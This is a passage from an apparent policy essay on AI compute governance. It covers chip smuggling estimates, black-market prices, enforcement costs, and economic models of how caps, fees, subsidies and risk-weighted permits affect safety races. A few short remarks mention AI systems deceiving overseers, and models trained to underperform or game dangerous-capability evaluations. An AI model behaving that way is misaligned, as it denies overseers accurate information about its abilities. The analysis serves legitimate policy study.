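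NBER's *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2002), a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that evasion rose dramatically above the median tax rate of 34 percent, and that raising taxes might even reduce revenue. At a rate of 33 percent, one more point raises the tax on each reported dollar of imports by about 3 percent. If the same quantity of goods crosses the border but reported imports fall by about 3 percent, the government collects no extra revenue.

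Fisman and Wei also found less evasion on products whose close substitutes carried high taxes too. This suggests that some importers had been declaring goods as similar products with lower rates. A chip charge that starts at a performance threshold would likewise tempt importers to declare chips as models that fall below it.

These numbers don't transfer directly to chips. China's tariffs applied to thousands of products and many importers, while a 25 percent charge on Nvidia's sales falls on one large company with audited accounts. But that advantage exists only at the first sale. Once other companies own the chips, a government faces a problem more like China's.

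### The refrigerant black market of the 1990s

Around 1990 the United States introduced an excise tax on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, and set quotas that limited production and imports to 1986 levels. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice*, it banned imports from 1996, while tens of millions of older cars still had air conditioners that needed the gas.

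The result was a large price gap. The Minnesota Daily reported that CFCs sold for less than $2 a pound in India or Mexico and for $13 to $20 on the American black market. ACHR News puts the tax at $4.35 a pound in the mid-1990s, more than twice the cost of production. Even after later increases, the tax accounted for only about a third to a half of the gap. Most of the rest probably came from the limits on supply.

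The tax also led to evasion. Mahoney's *Imported CFC-12 bypasses tax, sells for less, say producers* describes complaints that importers were exploiting vague rules on used refrigerant. Everyone arrested in the early cases had ties to the legitimate refrigerant business, as the theory of camouflage predicts.

Officials estimated that smugglers had brought 20 million pounds into the country in one year. Officials had seized only 1.5 million pounds in total. The American production quota for 1995 was 150 million pounds. *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs* reports a worldwide estimate for the mid-1990s of up to 38,000 tons a year, about 20 percent of the legal trade.

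Financial penalties were small compared with the wedge. The EPA describes a company president in Florida who admitted illegally importing over 8 million pounds. A court fined him $375,000 and ordered him to forfeit over $13 million, about $1.70 a pound in total. With a wedge of at least $11 a pound, penalties of that size would have deterred smuggling only if officials caught about three quarters of shipments. The court also sentenced him to 37 months in prison, which may have been a bigger deterrent.

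### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, estimated that buyers linked to China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) used a statistical model based on reported cases and gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data "likely unreliable".

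Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents diverted through 2025 and describes two ways of estimating the total. The first yields 530,000, using court cases and press reports about chips leaving the legal supply chain, adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The second yields 700,000, using the number of sellers in China and the volumes they handled. The agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears, because the seller-based estimate takes several assumptions from CNAS.

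| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | | 103,000 | |
| ChinaTalk | | 216,000 | | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 159,000 | 480,000 |

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, produced its figures by extending the CNAS estimate. According to Epoch AI's figures, the number of smuggled chips rose by two thirds in 2025 while their computing power tripled. Newer chips had become available, but smugglers also had a reason to prefer them. Smuggling a powerful chip costs about as much as smuggling a weak one and is about as risky, so the most valuable chips are the most profitable to smuggle. The cap on Japanese cars similarly gave lawful exporters a reason to favor more valuable models.

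The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists discover about a quarter of it, partly by analogy with tax evasion, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. Publicly alleged cases total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for about 90 percent of that.

By April 2026, the US Justice Department had indicted several employees of the American server maker Supermicro, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. It said specifically that $510 million of them went to China in April and May 2025. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That gap does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.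 Proven cases are much smaller. A plea deal involving the company Hao Global covered about 1,800 H100s.

The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had used thousands of smuggled chips to build a new model, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and that it "seems far-fetched".

### Black-market prices before and after the H200 decision

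The price gap that smugglers could profit from may have been small in 2024. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* cites a Financial Times report that renting restricted Nvidia chips cost less in Chinese data centers than in American ones. But rental prices also depend on electricity costs and how many data centers are idle, so they only roughly indicate what a smuggler could charge.

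The American ban on the H20 from April to July 2025 comes closer to testing what happens when a legal supply stops. China had bought almost $18 billion of these chips before the ban. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of other controlled chips entered China during those months. Black-market demand seemed to fall when American officials lifted the ban, but it is unclear whether demand recovered after China restricted H20 imports. Reporters were also looking harder for smuggling at the time, so part of the apparent increase could be due to better detection.

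Black-market prices for Nvidia servers in China rose after President Trump announced in December 2025 that the H200 could be sold there. Around the time of the announcement, a server with eight B300s, which remain banned in China, cost about 4 million yuan ($589,000). By June 2026 it cost more than 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that servers with five-year-old A100s had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. Deliveries of H200s began in August, but B300 prices kept rising. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that sellers were asking up to $3.4 million in late November, five to six times the American price.

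Hardly any legal chips arrived, so this is not a fair test of whether legal sales undercut smugglers. The Standard reported in the spring that both governments had approved H200 exports but could not agree on the conditions, and that this uncertainty had pushed up B300 prices. Demand for AI services was also growing quickly. Semafor attributed the price rise to a crackdown that had "dried up black market supply".

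Under a ban or a cap, successful enforcement makes the remaining smuggled chips more valuable. In the example, if officials made smugglers' costs rise twice as fast, smuggling under the ban would fall from 233,000 chips to 140,000, and the price would rise from about $38,300 to $43,000. High black-market prices can therefore mean that enforcement is working, but they also attract new smugglers. At $3.4 million a server, a penalty of twice the American price would deter smugglers only if officials caught about 60 percent of shipments, even ignoring transport costs.

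Restricting lawful rentals has widened the price gap that smugglers profit from. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that sellers outside China offered thousands of B300s after the November rule, including chips meant for data centers with Chinese customers. Rental prices in Asia dipped while asking prices in China rose. The rule may reduce the total compute available to Chinese companies, but each smuggled chip is now worth more to the smuggler.

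### What officials would have to check

Each instrument requires different evidence, and failing to collect it has different consequences.

To enforce a cap, officials have to count chips and make sure none arrive uncounted. A fixed fee requires the same count and a record of payment for each chip. A revenue share also requires sellers to report their prices honestly. If the monopolist in the earlier example charges $31,700 but reports $20,000, a 25 percent share brings in about $2,900 less per chip. Chips are often sold together with networking equipment and support, so even an honest seller may have to decide how much of the bill was for the chips. Underreporting prices costs the government money but does not directly increase the number of chips, whereas undercounting chips under a cap does.

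Tradable permits need a registry that follows each permit through every resale. If officials must also approve the chip's user, they have to track who has the chip. But a competitive permit market lets them see how profitable cheating has become. If the permit price rises from $20,000 to $30,000, officials can see that the smuggler's wedge has also risen by $10,000. Under free, non-transferable licenses, they would have to rely on rumors from the black market.

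All of these instruments work better if officials can track chips after the first sale. CNAS recommends that exporters notify BIS of exports and changes of ownership. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certified distributors, approved shipping companies and digital shipping records.

Officials could also use the chips themselves to help verify their location. In one approach, a server at a known location sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. The method works well for showing that a chip is in Texas rather than China, but poorly for distinguishing Hong Kong from Shenzhen. It also doesn't stop anyone from using a chip that has stopped replying, though the missing replies would give officials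 a place to start looking. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, since making it tamper-proof is an unrealistic standard.

CNAS says BIS could already require owners outside the United States to verify their chips' locations as a condition of importing them. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location checks for controlled chips. Its supporters were still urging Congress to pass it in 2026.

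### Paying for enforcement

BIS has had little money to do any of this. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the agency's annual budget for enforcing export controls was about $55 million. For 2026, the White House asked Congress to raise the agency's total budget from $191 million to $313 million.

CNAS expects fines to cover the cost of better enforcement, because several of the reported cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. That assumes the government can collect the fines, but many of the people and companies involved are outside the United States, and some have few assets that American courts can reach.

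Rewards for informants would cost the government little unless a tip led to a penalty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects, and CNAS calculates that this program has helped bring in $7 billion to $22 billion since 2011. At the same rates, a $200 million penalty for chip smuggling would earn an informant $20 million to $60 million. Senators from both parties introduced a bill to create such a program in April 2025.

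Charges on legal sales could cover the cost too. A 25 percent charge on Nvidia's best quarter of licensed sales to China would raise about five times the $122 million increase that the White House requested. But BIS can spend only what Congress gives it, and reserving a percentage of the revenue for BIS would give its licensing officials a stake in approving sales. A fixed annual sum would avoid that conflict, though Congress would have to cover the shortfall if sales collapsed.

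Enforcement pays for itself more easily under a fee than under a cap with free licenses. In the competitive example, each smuggled chip that officials stop under the fee sends a buyer back to the legal market and brings in $20,000. An additional $122 million of enforcement would break even if it stopped about 6,100 chips. Under the cap, stopping a chip brings in no revenue beyond any fine, but it reduces compute in the restricted country.

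## Do higher prices or tighter caps make developers safer?

A cap or a fee limits how much compute developers use, but not what they use it for. A developer with fewer chips may take more care with each model, or it may cut safety work to keep up with rivals. In economic models, raising the price of all compute has only a small effect on safety, which can be positive or negative. Rewarding developers directly for safety works better in theory, but it requires a reliable way to measure safety.

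### When expensive compute makes rivals safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race between developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. If a developer spends *x* units on performance and *z* units on safety, then

performance = *B* × *x*^β

odds of safety = *A* × *z*^α / performance^θ.

The odds of safety compare the chance that a developer avoids causing a disaster with the chance that it causes one, so odds of 19 to 1 mean a 95 percent chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive each kind of research is. The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute. At α = 0.5, four times as much safety compute doubles the odds. In this model, θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance,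 and in the main version, if any developer causes a disaster, none of them wins the prize.

When rivals are identical, a higher price for compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ > α/β. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that multiplying all compute by *c* multiplies the odds of safety by *c*^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, doubling all compute multiplies the odds by about 0.84 when θ is 1.5, and by about 1.19 when θ is 0.5. So if developers respond to a higher price by cutting both uses of compute, they become safer when θ is 1.5 and less safe when θ is 0.5.

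Developers also change how they divide their compute, which weakens the effect. Suppose two identical developers each start with odds of 19 to 1, and a disaster would harm each of them as much as winning would benefit them. The table shows the chance that neither causes a disaster after both have adjusted.

| Change | If θ = 1.5 | If θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Price of all compute doubles, or a cap halves each developer's compute | 91.0% | 89.2% |
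| Price of safety compute alone halves | 91.7% | 92.2% |

When θ is 1.5, doubling the price halves the compute developers buy but also lowers the share they spend on safety from 35 to 32 percent, which cancels about half of the benefit.

The cap and the price increase share a row because they affect identical developers in the same way. Under either rule, a developer divides its compute so that the last unit would be worth as much in safety as in performance. When chips get cheaper, a fixed cap keeps compute where it is, but developers facing a fixed fee buy more, which makes them less safe if θ is high and safer if θ is low.

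Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues mention an experiment in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly with size, as a sign that cheaper compute might sometimes improve safety. But a system that can deceive its overseers may be much harder to make safe than a chatbot, which would mean a high θ. The model also makes simplifying assumptions. Developers cannot enter or leave the race, they choose only once, and compute is their only input. The results are patterns found by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values, and they have not been proved to hold in general.

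### Charging developers different prices

A government could also make compute cheaper for some developers than for others. In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer brings the chance of a disaster close to zero, because that developer gets so far ahead that it can stop worrying about rivals and use its compute for safety. This works only if developers care about winning and not about how good the winning system is. Otherwise, the favored developer would keep improving performance.

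A small subsidy can do harm, because it may give the favored developer only a slight lead and tempt its rival to catch up by neglecting safety. If safety gets much harder as performance improves, subsidizing the stronger developer is better than subsidizing the weaker one, but subsidizing neither may be best. A fee exemption for small companies that helps a weak developer catch up with the leader could therefore make both less careful.

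Subsidizing the more cautious developer can also backfire. If the two developers differ only slightly, the rival may take more risks to keep up, and the cautious developer's extra safety work may not offset the added risk. The subsidy usually helps when the rival believes that safety is trivially easy, at least where only the winner can cause a disaster.

In his own summary of the paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Mckay Jensen concludes that changing prices alone is not "an especially promising way to improve safety". He thinks a discount for passing a safety audit would probably work much better. The last row of the table shows that a discount only on safety compute helps at both values of θ, which supports his view.

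In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a tax credit for AI safety research, which would work like that discount. They write that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. A credit would make safety research cheaper without making capability research more expensive, which matters to a government that fears falling behind China. But companies would have a reason to label capability research as safety research, and much research serves both purposes.

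### Permits that cost more for riskier developers

Under Christoph's risk-weighted permits, a developer that does well in an independent evaluation needs fewer permits for the same training run. He does not suggest numbers, so suppose a run uses 100 units of compute and permits cost $1 million each. If passing the evaluation gives a multiplier of 0.8 and failing gives 1.5, the developer pays $80 million if it passes and $150 million if it fails. Passing saves it $70 million, so it will pay for any safeguards that let it pass and cost less than that.

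The same $70 million also rewards cheating. Suppose real safeguards cost $50 million, but the developer can instead train its model to do well on the test for $10 million. It would gain $20 million with safeguards and $60 million by cheating. If auditors only take back the $70 million from cheats they catch, they would have to catch 57 percent of them to make safeguards as profitable as cheating. With an additional fine of $330 million, catching 10 percent would be enough. Christoph relies on random audits and escalating penalties for this reason.

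Cheating would also loosen the cap. With 1,000 permits, developers can use 667 units of compute if they all have a multiplier of 1.5, and 1,250 if they all have 0.8. If every developer cheated to get from 1.5 to 0.8, total compute would nearly double without any improvement in safety.

Bank regulation has used similar weights since 1988. Under the international Basel rules, a bank had to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. A $100 million loan required $8 million of capital if its weight was 100 percent, and $4 million if its weight was 50 percent. Later rules let large banks calculate many weights with their own models. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks held mortgage securities that had low weights but turned out to be very risky.

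Regulators then set a minimum amount of capital for a bank's total assets, however safe those assets appear. They also limited how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. A compute regulator could copy both rules by capping total unweighted compute and setting a minimum multiplier. In the example, an unweighted cap of 1,000 units would stop cheating developers from reaching 1,250.

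*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) also borrows from banking. It multiplies a model's training compute by factors for how independently the model acts and how widely it is connected to other systems. The second factor has a minimum for very capable models, so that one in an isolated test environment never counts as risk-free. The paper defends using estimates for these factors by noting that bank risk weights are estimates too.

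The comparison with banks makes AI evaluations look more reliable than they are. Borrowers default every year, so bank regulators can compare the weights with actual losses. Evaluators of frontier AI have no record of catastrophes to check their multipliers against, and the risk they most want to measure comes from models more capable than any they have tested.

Timing is also a problem, because a developer needs its permits before it trains a model and evaluators can test the model only afterwards. Evaluators could judge the developer beforehand by its security and its earlier models, or the regulator could charge the higher amount at the start and refund the difference if the finished model passes. In the example, the developer would pay $150 million before the run and get $70 million back after passing.

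### Where should the compute for safety come from?

A developer that does more safety work has to take compute for it from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research, which makes models more powerful. In the paper's scenario, a developer starts by using 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. At full speed, the developer takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

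Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe in this period and repeats the main calculations with 25 percent. The higher figure comes from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Neither figure is estimated from data, so the results are conditional on the assumptions.

Taking compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it keeps each generation of dangerous models in use for longer and makes customers wait for better ones. How much service customers lose by waiting depends on how much compute they can use once capability research is finished. If they can use more than 63.5 percent of the total, taking safety compute from customers reduces danger more for the same loss of service, by about a third at 95 percent. If they can use only the 45 percent they had before, taking it from research is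 better by about the same margin.

If customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of the service they would otherwise get during the 18 months, the share of compute used for safety can rise from 5 to 14.8 percent. This lowers the assumed chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Using more of the safety compute early, so that safety starts with more than a third of all compute, lowers the chance to 51 percent, because early safety research protects against everything that follows. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent at full speed, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

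The answer changes for a developer that spends more than about 64 percent of its compute on research. That developer should take the compute for more safety from capability research, however much compute its customers can use. Gan finds that Anthropic spent at least 73 percent of its compute budget in the first half of 2026 on things other than paying customers, and concludes that Anthropic should move compute from capability research to safety. But the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the research share may be below 64 percent.

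The assumption that danger ends after the 18 months matters far more than who pays. When Gan assumes instead that the danger continues, one of his customer-funded plans leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

An ordinary fee or cap leaves all these choices to the developer, and a token tax could push compute from customers into capability research.

One proposal from the AI Futures Project would directly regulate how developers divide their compute. They would have to use at least 70 percent to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else. Auditors would check that developers publish the results and most of the code from the safety research, so they would not have to decide what counts as safety research. A company that used this compute to improve its models would be helping its competitors. However, companies may keep their best methods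 out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them.

### Why rivals give back some of the gain

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition to Gan's single-developer model, again with the assumed 75 percent. Three developers compete for a prize and share the danger, so each takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed adds. If they agreed on the research share best for them jointly, the 18 months would lengthen to 69 and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent.

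A minimum safety share achieves less than this because developers still race each other. If a regulator makes all three developers spend 25 percent of their compute on safety, they raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent and stop serving customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls, but only to 54 percent. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

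Rationing compute would slow the race, but a one-time cut would slow it only a little. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises only with the square root of compute. If a cap halved every developer's compute throughout, and developers divided it as before, the 18-month period would lengthen to about 22 months. If the cap instead froze compute at its starting level, the period would last almost 32 months. A regulator who wants to gain time should therefore focus more on the growth of compute than on its level.

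Safety research may not end the race even if it goes very well. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety improves at a steady rate. In some circumstances, both firms keep racing even if safety improves almost as fast as they can develop.

Growing compute also undermines agreements between countries. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), two countries pause development but keep adding chips. As the country that is behind gains chips, it can catch up faster if it secretly resumes development. In the paper's example, the time it needs falls from 12 months to less than 6 after two years. Each country then has less time to respond to cheating and must spend more on monitoring. After about 19 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, while doubling it makes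 the agreement unworkable from the start.

Limiting new chips during a pause should make the agreement to pause last longer, but giving both countries the same amount of compute might shorten it. In Gan's example, a country that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

### What scarcity does to methods, safety budgets and competition

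A shortage of chips, like expensive permits, rewards developers for needing less compute. Bornstein and Bedi argue that the industry has neglected efficiency because using more resources is a simpler way to improve AI. If so, companies under a cap may find efficiency gains that others have overlooked.

DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 for about $5.6 million on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. Its engineers wrote special code to work around the slow links between the chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that the cost was roughly what one would expect from the steady fall in training costs across the industry. The $5.6 million left out earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. Scarcity clearly shaped DeepSeek's engineering, but nobody can say how much faster its methods improved than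 they would have with unlimited chips.

Even a modest increase in how fast a company improves its methods could offset a cap over several years. Suppose a cap halves a company's compute, but the shortage leads it to improve its methods threefold each year instead of 2.5-fold. The company would make up for the lost compute in just under four years. Companies outside the cap could also adopt any methods it published, and they would still have more chips.

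Raising performance through better methods may also be more dangerous than raising it with more chips. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, with θ at 1.5, a developer that quadruples its compute for both performance and safety doubles its performance, and its odds of safety fall by 29 percent. If it instead doubles performance through better methods on the same chips, its safety compute does not grow and the odds fall by 65 percent, unless the new methods also help safety research. A cap that leads developers to improve efficiency instead of adding compute could therefore leave them less safe at any given level of performance.

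A second worry is that companies short of compute will cut safety work first. But by Anthropic's rough estimate, only about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. If a similar developer lost 30 percent of its compute, ending all safety research would make up only a small part of the loss. It might gain more by shortening pre-release tests, which take time as well as chips.

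The effect of scarcity on safety may depend on how many companies are competing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner. It also makes the outcome more dangerous when there are many firms, but safer when there are few, because they spend enough of the extra resources on safety. If the model is right, a tight cap on a handful of frontier developers would delay advanced AI but make it more dangerous when it arrived.

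Their model also implies that having fewer firms is better, because when more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. In Gan's model, where each developer has its own compute, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two developers to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.

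High compute prices could produce a concentrated market by driving out companies with less money, but the survivors would be the richest companies, not necessarily the most careful. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) warns that a dominant AI company might become too big to fail, which would weaken the government's power over it. The models that favor concentration leave out this political risk. CNAS also acknowledges that having many companies would make it harder to control access to powerful AI and to agree on safety practices.

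### Making access depend on safety

A government could refuse compute to careless developers instead of charging them more. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who accept oversight may train potentially dangerous frontier models. They would have to notify the government before a large training run, describe their security, report large data centers and share the results of safety tests. CNAS suggests a milder version, attaching basic safety and security conditions to government approval of AI infrastructure. The American caps of 2025 similarly offered larger allowances to data center operators that met security rules.

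Refusing access to developers without adequate safeguards gives them a much stronger incentive to adopt them than a discount does. Suppose a training run would earn a developer $500 million before the cost of safeguards, and adequate safeguards cost $100 million. A $70 million permit discount would not persuade the developer to pay for them. If it cannot train without them, it will pay, because it still earns $400 million. Refusing access also prevents a rich but reckless developer from paying more to train without safeguards, which risk-weighted permits would allow.

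But the developer would also gain more by cheating or pressuring the evaluators. And once it has met the standard, it has no reason to do any better, whereas a sliding multiplier keeps rewarding improvement. The standard may also be wrong. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that a regulator has to commit to a rule before it knows how productive safety research will be. A risk limit that looks achievable may turn out to require a very long delay.

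Security conditions are easier to enforce than conditions about a model's behavior. Before any chips arrive, an inspector can check who may enter a data center or copy a model. Behavior is harder to judge, partly because developers may train models to perform badly when evaluators test them for dangerous abilities. The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could probably detect this with additional training and automated audits. It is more worried that companies will pressure evaluators to call their models safe.

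An evaluation requirement also needs enough evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would make a government agency test every frontier model before its release. The agency could not block a model, and developers could release one if the agency missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would hardly restrain anyone. Without a deadline, developers would have to wait, and the shortage of evaluators would become another, unintended cap on AI development.

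The government also needs a way to respond if a developer becomes careless after gaining access. A cloud company can cut off a developer's access within hours, but a chipmaker cannot take back chips it has sold. A condition attached to a sale therefore mainly influences developers who expect to need more chips.
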